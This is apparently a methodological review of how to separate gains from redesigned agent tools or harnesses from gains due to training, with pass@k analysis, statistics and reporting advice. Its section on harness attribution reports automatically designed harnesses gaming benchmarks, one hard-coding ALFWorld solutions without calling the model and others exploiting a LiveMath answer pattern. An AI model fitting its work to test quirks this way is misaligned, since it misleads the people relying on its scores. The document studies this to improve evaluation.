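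Kim and colleagues describe such a use for their findings, in which a developer trains a small model for one fixed workflow because it is much cheaper to run than a leading model. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* argues that success based on familiar names should not count as genuine capability, but that goes too far for the spreadsheet company. Even if the company renames its tools, it can avoid the resulting loss at almost no cost with a short program that translates the model's old calls into the new ones, much as Liu and colleagues' adapter translates calls from any of their schemas.

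The objection is weaker when the change goes beyond names. A translator cannot make an agent use an operation it has never practised, and real products often gain new tools. It can also be hard to predict which changes matter. In the MiniWoB++ experiments, just reversing the order of the fields the agent reads lowered its score by 66 points. Also, not everyone who uses a trained model controls its tools. When a team publishes its checkpoint, other developers will run it in their own harnesses. Orchard's models lost about half or more of their success rate when run in other harnesses.

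Whether interface-specific skill counts as a training gain therefore depends on what the team claims. Training with GRPO under ALFWorld's low harness raised the 7B model's success rate by 48 points with those tools, and that remains true however the model performs with regrouped tools. But the model scores below its untrained version when the same 13 operations are grouped into five tools, which makes it hard to defend the much broader claim that training taught it to do household tasks.

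## Do the two kinds of gain make an agent more reliable, or able to do more?

Suppose an agent makes many attempts at each of ten tasks. It succeeds in 40% of its attempts at five of them and never at the other five, so its pass@1 is 20%. One change raises its success rate on the first five tasks to 80%. Another leaves that rate alone and raises the rate on the other five from zero to 40%. Both changes bring pass@1 to 40%, but only the second lets the agent solve anything new, and pass@10 shows the difference:

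| Agent | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 49.7% |
| More reliable on the same five tasks | 40% | 50.0% |
| Able to do five more tasks | 40% | 99.4% |

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of change elicitation and the second expansion. Nearly all the interface and training effects in the earlier tables are differences in pass@1, so they can't show whether a gain was elicitation or expansion.

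### Estimating pass@k

To estimate pass@k, researchers make n attempts at each task, with n at least as large as k, and count the successes, c. The estimate for that task is

1 − choose(n − c, k) / choose(n, k),

where choose(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those picks that contain only failures. If an agent succeeds in 4 of 10 attempts, 15 of the 45 possible pairs contain only failures, so its pass@2 on the task is 67%. The benchmark's pass@k is the average over its tasks. When k equals n, it is the share of tasks the agent solved at least once, which researchers call coverage.

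Coverage depends on the number of attempts. An agent with a 0.5% chance of solving a task will fail 64 times in a row about 73% of the time, so a task or two can look newly solved or newly lost by luck. Guessing can also raise coverage, since an agent that picks at random among four options will almost certainly pick the right one within 64 attempts. Tests of repaired code or checks of a saved workbook are much harder to pass by accident.

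A customer who gets one attempt benefits only from a higher pass@1. Coverage matters when a reliable check can pick out a successful attempt. It also matters for further RL, which needs some successes to learn from.

### Two routes to one score

In the search-question experiments in *WHALE*, changing only the harness and changing only the weights led to the same score. The new harness mostly improved retrieval, while training mostly improved how the model used the documents. When the agent had a document containing the answer, it answered correctly up to 80% of the time after training, compared with 57% with the new harness. Kim and colleagues report average success over eight attempts for these runs, so we can't tell whether either change solved questions that the original agent never could.

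Interfaces should be able to expand what an agent can do, because a tool can give the model something it would otherwise have to guess, whereas training changes how likely the model is to write each possible reply. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove a simple version of this claim. If a solution needs an unpredictable string of m bits that a tool can compute, a model without the tool has only a 2^−m chance of writing it correctly. They also make the more practical argument that tools shorten what the model has to write. A Python loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, but checking the numbers one by one in prose would exceed any limit on the model's output.

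Neither argument shows that a particular redesign lets an agent do more. An agent that already has Python can delete a column without a `delete_columns` tool, so the tool may only make it succeed more often.

### Optimised harnesses against stronger models

*Elicitation or Expansion?* measured this for automatic harness design, using Meta-Harness, the same system that *WHALE* used for its harness search. Here Claude Opus 5 wrote the new versions of the harness, and the weights of the model being tested stayed fixed. Kim and colleagues compared each optimised harness with the original, and with a stronger reference that used the original harness with either a larger model from the same family or the same model with more reasoning effort.

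Three of the benchmarks give the model all the information in one input. The model must name a disease from its symptoms (Symptom2Disease), predict criminal charges from the facts of a case (LawBench) or predict the ingredients of a chemical reaction (USPTO). GPT-OSS-20B made 64 attempts at each task, and GPT-OSS-120B was the reference.

| Benchmark | Measure | 20B, original harness | 20B, optimised harness | 120B, original harness |
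|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench | pass@1 | 18.9% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| | pass@64 | 53% | 56% | 60% |
| Symptom2Disease | pass@1 | 82.1% | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| | pass@64 | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| USPTO | pass@1 | 6.3% | 9.6% | 16.9% |
| | pass@64 | 28% | 32% | 35% |

On LawBench, the optimised harness put the small model 16.05 points ahead of the large one with a single attempt. The lead was gone by the eleventh attempt, and after 64 the small model was 4 points behind. With the original harness, the small model had solved 53 tasks at least once. With the optimised harness, it solved 49 of those and 7 others. More frequent success on the 49 accounts for 21.0 of the 25.1 points that the harness added to pass@1, so most of the gain was elicitation.

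Even the three-point rise in LawBench coverage is doubtful. The models ran at temperature zero, which removes most randomness from their output, so attempts differed largely because the harness gave the model different material each time. The original harness drew new worked examples, and the optimised one rebuilt its notes from a pool of examples. When Kim and colleagues had the optimised harness build its notes once and reuse them, pass@1 barely changed but coverage fell back to 53%.

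The other two benchmarks involve interaction, and the agents made 128 attempts at each task. In HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B searches for passages to answer a question, with Qwen3-32B as the reference. In AppWorld, GPT-OSS-120B writes code to operate simulated phone and web applications, and the reference is the same model with high instead of medium reasoning effort. Over all tasks, the optimised harnesses came close to the references both with one attempt and with 128.

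Optimising the harness raised coverage of hard tasks more on AppWorld than on HotpotQA. On hard AppWorld tasks, coverage rose from 82.54% with the original harness to between 88.89% and 92.06% with the optimised ones, or from 52 of the 63 tasks to between 56 and 58. This is evidence that the agent could do more, although high reasoning effort also reached 92.06% without any redesign. On hard HotpotQA questions, coverage rose from 70.7% to at most 73.2%, while the larger model reached 78.0%. Kim and colleagues then repeated the HotpotQA optimisation with more hard questions among the practice tasks. This raised pass@1 on hard questions from 56.9% to 59.3% but did not change coverage.

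### Why interaction leaves more room

One HotpotQA question is about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question as its second search, and in 128 attempts it never retrieved the article on George Litto, which the answer required. The optimised harness instead searched for the name that the first search had found. It retrieved the article in 125 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

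On LawBench, the facts of the case are in the input from the start, so a harness can only change how the model uses them. In an interactive task, it also affects what the agent does next, and therefore what the agent sees. This plausibly explains why the optimised harnesses kept pace with stronger models on the interactive benchmarks, but Kim and colleagues offered the explanation after seeing the results, and the two groups of benchmarks also used different models. Coverage also barely changed on the hard HotpotQA questions, even though they are interactive.

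### The same dispute about reinforcement learning

Researchers had already debated this question for training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

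Lucky guesses don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller check. Counting only its single most likely answer, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 29 problems wrong before RL and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

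*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the usual explanation. RL strengthens solutions that already work often, so rare ones can disappear, and problems with no successes stay unsolved.

Later results show that this limit comes from common training recipes, not from RL itself. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B failed every problem in a family of programming puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each, but solved the whole family after RL in several stages. Kim and colleagues also cite work that finds broader coverage after RL when an answer counts only if its reasoning is valid. They cite controlled experiments, too, in which the outcome depended on the model's pretraining and the difficulty of its training tasks. Imitating a stronger model can also add abilities. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning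 outperformed the version without that training at every number of attempts tested.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao et al., 2026) reports that RL does expand what a model can do when it acts as an agent with tools. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with a search tool on 200 questions, once by RL and once by SFT. The clearest results come from 100 test questions that need two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the untrained model solved 77, the RL model 81 and the SFT model 73. The RL model's pass@1 was slightly lower than the untrained model's, the reverse of the pattern in mathematics.

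The evidence for expansion is thin. After RL, the model solved five questions it couldn't solve before and lost one, and six fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly 22% of the time. A checkpoint from 150 steps earlier had solved only 78 questions. The evidence for a difference between RL and SFT is stronger, since nine questions were solvable only after RL and one only after SFT. This need not contradict Yue's finding about imitation, because the demonstrations here followed a fixed template instead of a stronger model's reasoning. After SFT, the model tried about 15 different sequences of searches per question, down from 40.

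### An interface-by-training table for pass@k

No published study appears to report pass@k for every cell of a table that crosses a redesigned interface with training. Zhai and colleagues come nearest, because they tested each checkpoint with several limits on the number of search rounds. These are their results on the two-search questions:

| Checkpoint | One round, pass@1 | One round, pass@64 | Five rounds, pass@1 | Five rounds, pass@64 |
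|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.7% | 67% | 36.3% | 77% |
| SFT | 14.6% | 54% | 27.4% | 73% |
| RL | 27.2% | 71% | 33.5% | 81% |

The extra rounds add 10 points of coverage to both the untrained model and the RL model, and RL adds 4 points at either limit, so the interaction is zero. The extra rounds add 19 points to the SFT model, an interaction of +9. But a limit on rounds is closer to a compute budget than to a new interface. Each trained model comes from a single training run, and neither has a counterpart trained with one round, so the row for TA is missing.

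Lin and Xu compared Qwen3-8B without tools or training with a version trained by RL to use Python. On 512 hard competition problems, the trained version led by 15.4 points at pass@1 and by 13.7 at pass@256. That is strong evidence of expansion, but the comparison changes both the tools and the training (U under A against TB under B), so it can't show which of them produced the new solutions. *WHALE* and *VACE* (2026) both include runs that change only the harness, only the weights, and both, but they compare these runs by average score, which doesn't separate reliability from expansion.

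Yu and colleagues could fill the gap without running anything new. They ran each machine-learning task in *MLToolBench* ten times in each of the four cells they tested, so they could calculate pass@10 from the existing results. That would show whether the diagnostic tools let the trained model improve programs it had never improved, or only made it succeed more often.

### Is the interface gain itself sound?

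A higher score under a new interface may be neither elicitation nor expansion in any useful sense. The designer may have fitted the interface to quirks of the test, or the new harness may simply do more work per task. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, measured how much of the gain from automatic harness design has these causes. For each redesigned harness they built two comparison versions. One is the original harness with as much computation as the new one uses, for example by running it ten times and taking a majority vote. The other is the new harness with every shortcut they could find switched off. The gain then divides into three parts:

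- Overfitting is the new harness's score minus its score without the shortcuts.
- Extra computation is the original harness's score with matched computation minus its ordinary score.
- The remainder is the new harness's score without shortcuts minus the original's with matched computation.

A language model does most of the analysis, and a person reviews how it matched computation between the agents being compared and which shortcuts it disabled. For example, a new harness for Qwen3-4B solved 13 more of 48 SWE-bench Verified tasks than the original harness. It warned the model whenever a repair added 12 lines or deleted 8, because successful repairs in those tasks had been short. With that warning disabled, the new harness solved 3 fewer tasks. It also made 1.44 times as many model calls, and the original harness solved 3 more tasks when given the same computation. The remaining gain of 7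 tasks came from other changes, such as telling the model when an edit had not altered any file.

Ding and colleagues applied the method to three design systems and 11 models in 25 settings, 21 of which had a statistically significant gain on the tasks used for tuning. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. Those averages hide a sharp difference between benchmarks, which appears when the 21 settings are grouped:

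| Benchmark | Settings | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (varied, creative answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

In ALFWorld, the harness for the smallest model grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and stopped calling the model. Instead, it used a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found and fixed steps for each chore, such as taking anything that needs cooling to the fridge. It completed every task used for tuning, and also 93.3% of the games set aside for testing, because those games have the same objects and rules. An ordinary held-out test would therefore not have shown that the agent no longer used a language model.

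LiveMath has a similar flaw. In 21 of the 35 tuning questions, one option states that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proven, and the option stating this was always the right answer. All three systems found the pattern. One resulting harness scored 100% on the test questions with that kind of option and 31% on the rest.

Choosing the harness by its score on separate validation tasks raised the final test score in 10 of 16 settings and lowered it in the other 6. Kim and colleagues saw a related failure when they moved their optimised classification harness to three new datasets, where its coverage was 6 to 11 points below the original's. The harness chose its instructions based on the number and length of the possible labels. For customers' banking questions, which need exactly one label, it chose instructions that allowed several, which suit criminal cases with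 several charges.

What counts as overfitting depends partly on purpose. The richest harness in the earlier ALFWorld training study also explained how to cool an object, which could count as a hard-coded recipe under Ding's definition. Someone testing whether a model can plan should remove that explanation, but a company whose robot will only work in one kitchen might reasonably keep it. The remainder is only an upper limit on real improvement, since some shortcuts may go unnoticed. Two of the SWE-bench harnesses had a remainder of 100% and still scored below the original on held-out tasks.

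### What this does to training's share

These problems distort the division between interface and training because the interface usually comes first. In the invented project, new tools raised success from 20% to 38% and training raised it to 50%, so training accounts for 12 of the 30 points gained, or 40%. Suppose 8 of the 18 interface points came from rules fitted to the test tasks. On equally hard new tasks, the untrained model would reach only 30% with the new tools. If the trained model depends on the same rules, it would reach 42%, and training's share would be 12 of 22 points, or 55%. If the model learned to work without those rules during training, it would still reach 50%, and training's share would be 20 of 30 points, or 67%. In both cases, tuning the interface on the test tasks made training's share look smaller than it was.

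The ALFWorld controller is the most extreme case. With the new interface, the untrained agent already scores 100% on the tuning tasks, so a staged report would attribute the entire gain to the interface and none to training, regardless of what the model had learned.

Extra computation is different because the customer does get the better result, but pays for it. If the new harness makes five attempts and votes, part of its gain comes from the extra computation, so the fair baseline is the old harness with five attempts and the same vote. Voting also turns occasional successes into regular ones, as RL tends to do, so a harness that votes can leave less for training to add. On HotpotQA, Kim and colleagues kept extra computation out of the comparison by capping both harnesses at four model calls and two searches per attempt.

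Training can also overfit. This may have happened with ToolCUA, which was trained partly on tasks from one benchmark and tested on an extension of it. Such overfitting inflates the gain measured at the second stage, so training's share of the total gain looks too large.

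## How should authors report the two stages?

A team that has redesigned its tools and trained a model can fill in four of the six cells with test runs alone, because it already has both interfaces and both the untrained and trained models. The claims it can then make depend on which cells it fills.

### Three designs

Suppose the invented project eventually measures all six scores:

| Checkpoint | Evaluated under A | Evaluated under B |
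|---|---|---|
| U (untrained) | 20% | 38% |
| TA (trained under A) | 46% | 47% |
| TB (trained under B) | 45% | 50% |

The team could also have stopped after three or four scores and still published something accurate:

| Design | Scores | Training runs | The authors may write | They may not write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | U under A, U under B, TB under B | One | "With the new tools in place, training raised success from 38% to 50%." | "Training adds 12 points whichever tools the agent uses." |
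| Four cells | The same, plus TB under A | One | "The new tools add 18 points before training and 5 points after it." | "A team that trains its model anyway will gain 5 points from the new tools." |
| Six cells | The same, plus TA under A and B | Two | "After equal training, an agent that had the new tools throughout scores 4 points higher than one that had the old tools throughout." | "Training made the model better at spreadsheets in general." |

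The minimum design measures the training effect only under B. It also measures the effect of the new tools on the untrained model, which is enough to correct a headline that credits training with all 30 points. Every paper that changes both the tools and the weights should report at least these three scores.

The fourth score adds the interaction but leaves open how much other teams would gain from building the new tools.

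Six cells are enough to answer that question if both training runs are equally good. A team that tunes its learning rate under B and then reuses it under A may handicap TA. Even with all six scores, authors who want to attribute a percentage of the gain to training have to state the order in which they counted the gains or say that they averaged over the orders.

Test runs take much less compute than training. In the schema experiments of Liu and colleagues, testing a model with one schema on all 2,748 requests took about 5 GPU-minutes, while two training runs took about 24 GPU-hours each. Tests on real software tasks cost more. Zhang and colleagues paid $216 to run three commercial models in three harnesses, or about $24 for the 200 attempts at coding tasks in each combination.

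### Cheap checks on a training gain

Authors who make a claim about general skill should test it with an interface that the designers did not use and the model was not trained on. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting performance over a small set of schemas verified to be equivalent. Authors should choose the new schema before they see TB's results, and run both U and TB with it. The schema also has to be different enough to be informative. Reordering the arguments hardly affected any model in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so a trained model that still performs well after reordering provides little evidence of general skill. Regrouping the tools is a much harder test.

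A small sample of tasks is enough to check a candidate schema's difficulty. Liu and colleagues ranked 32 schemas by each model's success on about 100 requests, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with those from the full set. With 800 requests, the correlation was 0.92. Rankings from simple test calls written from the tool descriptions alone correlated less well, at 0.52 to 0.57, because models often follow a calling convention on isolated calls but break it in a longer task.

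The rate of malformed calls before and after training is even easier to report, because the harness already logs rejected calls. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of autonomous agents, reports that its tool schema rejected 3.3% of calls across 14 models. If the rate falls from 30% to 2% during training, some of the gain probably comes from learning the format. But the rate can't be converted directly into points, since one rejected call may have no effect on the score and another may make the whole run fail.

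Some projects start from a checkpoint already trained under interface A and retrain it under interface B. Comparing the retrained model with the starting checkpoint mixes the effects of the new interface and the extra training. The fair control is to continue training a second copy of the checkpoint under A with an equal budget, as in the batched-click experiment.

Authors should decide in advance what counts as an equal budget. Two runs with the same number of attempts may use very different amounts of text if the new tools shorten each attempt. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, distinguishes the total effect of adding a component, including the computation it uses, from its effect under a common budget. Both are legitimate measurements, but the second requires a cap and a rule for allocating it, both set before the runs begin.

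### What to hold fixed

Cells in the same column should differ only in the weights, and cells in the same row only in the interface. The tasks, automatic checks, sampling settings, retries, token limits and machine should be the same in every cell. New tools often need new instructions. Authors can count these instructions as part of B and say so, or test them separately with the old tools, as Chi and colleagues did for their spreadsheet agent.

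Step limits need particular care when the redesign adds operations. If one call under B does the work of five under A, an agent can do far more under B within the same 50 steps. Zhang's review describes a related case, in which Hajimiri and colleagues tested three methods that let a web agent learn from earlier tasks. The plain agent matched or beat all three overall after the researchers raised its limit from 10 steps to 15 and shortened the page descriptions it read. Authors should report tokens and running time along with steps, and check whether a higher limit would close the gap between A and B.

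Authors should also test all the cells in the same period. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, which lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 points. A team that tested U before the websites changed and TB afterwards could conclude that training had made the agent worse. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore treats scores as comparable only if the authors fix and disclose the operating-system image, the application versions and the harness packages.

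Crashes can bias an interface effect too. Le and colleagues excluded infrastructure failures from their scores, which is reasonable when a server goes down. But when they tried a second model, Seed-Coder-8B, all 1,000 runs in OpenHands and all 1,000 in Qwen Code ended in harness errors, and they recorded both settings as unmeasurable. A customer would regard those runs as failures. If new tools crash more often than old ones, excluding crashes makes the new tools look better than they are. Authors should therefore set the exclusion rule beforehand and publish the number of excluded runs in each cell.

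### What to disclose

Zhang and colleagues propose that every benchmark submission include a "harness card". It has seven headings:

- **Execution:** the sandbox, the time limits and the maximum number of steps.
- **Tools:** the list of tools, their schemas and the form of error messages.
- **Context:** how much text the model can see, and how the harness shortens or retrieves older steps.
- **Scheduling:** the rules for retrying, stopping and returning to an earlier state.
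- **Observability:** the logs and checkpoints that remain after the run.
- **Verification:** the output parser and any automatic checks on the agent's work.
- **Governance:** permissions and points where a person must approve an action.

A two-stage paper could print the cards for A and B side by side so that readers can see whether the "new tools" came with a larger context or an extra retry. The full tool definitions and prompts belong in the released code.

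The card has no entry for when the team froze the interface or which tasks it used to design it. Both matter because the engineers may have fitted the tools to TB's behavior or to the test tasks. The safest order is to develop B on separate tasks, freeze it, train, and then run all the cells on unused tasks. Authors who worked in another order should describe it, along with the number of interfaces they tried.

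Even careful evaluators can miss leaks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) had already paid for a large set of runs for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* when they discovered a data leak in a customer-service harness that gives the model worked examples. They found the leak only by having a language model search the logs, and they dropped that harness from their analysis.

A version name can stay the same while the software or model it refers to changes. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ask for the digest of the software container that holds the test environment. A digest is calculated from the container's contents, so it changes whenever they do, while a name such as "latest" can later point to different contents. The paper also asks for the date of each run, because companies sometimes replace the model behind an unchanged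 name.

### How many tasks and training runs?

If an agent succeeds on half of 500 independent tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. This is roughly how far the measured score tends to fall from the agent's score on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. The difference between two independent scores like this has a standard error √2 times as large, about 3.2 points. An interaction combines four such scores, so its standard error is twice that of a single score, about 4.5 points.

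A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it excludes zero only if the measured interaction is at least about 9 points, positive or negative. The invented project's interaction of −13 points would meet that threshold. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true interaction of 5 points, the team would need about 3,100 tasks in each cell, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500.

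Running the same tasks in every cell improves this considerably, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers all the scores together. If ρ is the correlation between the results of any two cells on the same task, both variances shrink by a factor of 1 − ρ:

| Quantity | Independent tasks | Same tasks, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Difference between two scores | 3.2 | 2.2 |
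| Interaction | 4.5 | 3.2 |

If two agents each solve half of the 500 tasks and their results have a correlation of 0.5, they get different results on 125 tasks, compared with 250 if their results were unrelated. Authors should publish the results for each task so that readers can calculate these errors.

Zhang's review points out that counts of tasks gained and lost don't show how many tasks a change helped or harmed. On a set of 500 tasks, two identical agents that succeed half the time on every task would get different results on about 250. Le and colleagues reran an evaluation with the same configuration and found that about 6% of task results changed, because the server processes requests in varying groups. On 500 tasks, that is about 30 changed results, enough to move a score by about a point.

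Repeated attempts reduce this kind of luck. In the example with ρ = 0.5, four attempts at each task would cut the interaction's standard error from 3.2 points to 1.6 if the tools and the training helped with every task equally, and by less otherwise. But repeated attempts can't replace new tasks. *MLToolBench* made ten attempts at each of 25 in-domain tasks, which is not the same as testing 250 independent tasks. At 50% success, the standard error of one such score could be from 3.2 points, if all the tasks are equally hard, to 10 points, if every attempt at a task has the same result.

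No number of tasks or attempts reveals how much the result depends on luck in training, such as the order of the examples. That takes several training runs with different random seeds. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the team tests every checkpoint on the same 500 tasks with ρ = 0.5. These are the standard errors with one training run and with three:

| Comparison | One run per trained checkpoint | Three runs per trained checkpoint |
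|---|---|---|
| TB with U, both under B | 3.0 | 2.5 or less |
| TB under B with TA under A | 3.6 | 2.8 or less |

The 4-point advantage in the six-cell example could therefore be due to chance even with three runs of each kind. Luck in training affects the interaction in the four-cell design less, because any chance increase in TB's score that is equal under both interfaces cancels out.

Le and colleagues show how misleading a single training run can be. They trained their Within and Cross versions of RL three times each. In the unseen fifth harness, Cross led by 0.62 points in the first pair of runs and 0.05 in the second, and it trailed by 0.20 in the third. The average lead was 0.16 points, with a confidence interval from −0.41 to +0.72. That interval is probably too narrow, because it accounts for variation between tasks but not between training runs. A team that trains only once should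 limit its claim to the checkpoint it trained.

### One harness, a grid or the whole system?

Researchers disagree about which harness a published score should come from. Some want every model to run in the same one. *Claw-Eval* does this, using a harness with no model-specific prompts, wrappers or retry rules. Its main argument is reproducibility, since products such as Claude Code differ in their tools and change between releases, so nobody can repeat a score from one after an update. A common harness also saves money, because each model needs only one set of runs.

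The common harness may, however, suit some models better than others. *Claw-Eval* offers some evidence against a bias towards Claude, since its schema rejected a smaller share of calls from three other companies' models than from Claude Sonnet 4.6. But rejection rates only measure whether models can write valid calls, and a harness could still favour the way one company's models work. A common harness could also hide a real improvement if it uses the old tools, because a model trained with the new ones would be tested without them.

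A grid runs several models in several harnesses, which makes such biases visible. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, give the best statistical argument for it. They analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks and estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks models. Reliability here is the share of the variation between models' average scores that would persist with other tasks and harnesses. For t tasks and h harnesses,

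R = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MH/h + V_E/(t·h)),

where V_M is the variance between models, V_MT and V_MH measure how much the models' relative performance changes with the task and the harness, and V_E is the remaining variation.

Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by t. If V_MH is as large as V_M, a benchmark with two harnesses can't have a reliability above 1/(1 + 1/2), or 0.67, however many tasks it has. With eight harnesses, the limit rises to 0.89. In the real data, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and an unlimited number of similar tasks would have added at most 0.097. These estimates are uncertain because the nine benchmarks taken from HAL, the Princeton leaderboard, had only two or three harnesses each.

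Each added model or harness makes a grid more expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that testing one agent on a set of HAL benchmarks costs a median of about $800 in fees, and that a single run of GAIA can cost $2,829. Measuring the effect of training in each harness also requires a separate training run for each one.

The third position is to report only the whole system. Customers use a model and its harness together, and a company may have designed each to suit the other, so testing the model in somebody else's harness measures a product that nobody sells. The ranking of whole systems is also very stable. Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994 when they treated each combination of model and harness as one system. Zhang and colleagues, who argue for disclosure, accept that whole-system scores correctly describe deployed agents and object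 only when readers take them as a ranking of models.

Another team can't tell from a whole-system score whether to copy the tools or the training, and the score goes out of date when the company changes either one. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) addresses part of this problem by labelling what a score measures. A benchmark with a sound success check still receives only the label "model–scaffold system performance" if the harness makes decisions that readers might attribute to the model.

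These positions conflict less than they seem to because they suit different claims. A company comparing products can publish the whole-system score. A paper that claims a training gain has to hold the interface fixed while the weights change. The four-cell design does this twice, once with each interface. With U and TB as the two models, it matches the smallest grid that Zhang and colleagues consider valid. A team that releases its checkpoint for others to use should also test U and TB in a common harness.

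### Current practice

Public leaderboards have moved towards naming the harness. HAL lists the harness, model and cost of each result. Comparisons were much harder before HAL. Kapoor and colleagues found only two of their nine benchmarks where anyone had previously tested four or more of their chosen models in the same harness. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard had 101 agents from 23 harnesses when *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* collected its data, so most of the leaderboard's rankings compared whole systems.

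The papers that introduced popular benchmarks disclose much less. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after they couldn't decide which of two SWE-bench Verified scores to cite for what was nominally the same model. The scores came from different harnesses and were about ten points apart. The researchers graded twelve benchmark papers on how well each reported the benchmark version, harness, model settings, cost and types of failure. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for the four on older benchmarks without agents. None of the eight reported the cost of running the models or gave a container digest.

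One person did all the grading, and some of the grades are debatable. For example, the original SWE-bench paper received a zero for its harness because it tested models with a plain prompt and no agent, but "not applicable" would have been just as reasonable. The audit also covers only the original papers, not the rules the benchmarks use today.

Zhu and colleagues wrote a broader checklist for benchmark developers, which asks for open evaluation code, statistical significance and suitable baselines. They applied it to ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench and OSWorld, and none met every reporting requirement. Their results also show why even a trivial baseline is worth running. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and outperformed an agent based on GPT-4o. It passed those tasks because the correct response to an impossible request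 is to leave the database unchanged.

These schemes were not written for two-stage projects. The audit has no field for a baseline, and a harness card describes one configuration at a time. An author could satisfy both and still publish only U under A and TB under B. The scores that training studies report vary widely:

| Study | Scores reported | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues, spreadsheets | U under A and B, TB under B | TB under A, both TA scores |
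| *MLToolBench*, RL | U and TB under A and B | Both TA scores |
| *ToolCUA*, desktop tasks | U and TB under A and B, TA under A | TA under B |
| Kim and colleagues, ALFWorld | U and TA under A and B, TB under B | TB under A |
| *MLToolBench*, fine-tuning | All six, one of them only in a chart | None |

The *ToolCUA* and ALFWorld teams have each already trained both models they need, so each could complete its table by testing one of them with the other interface.
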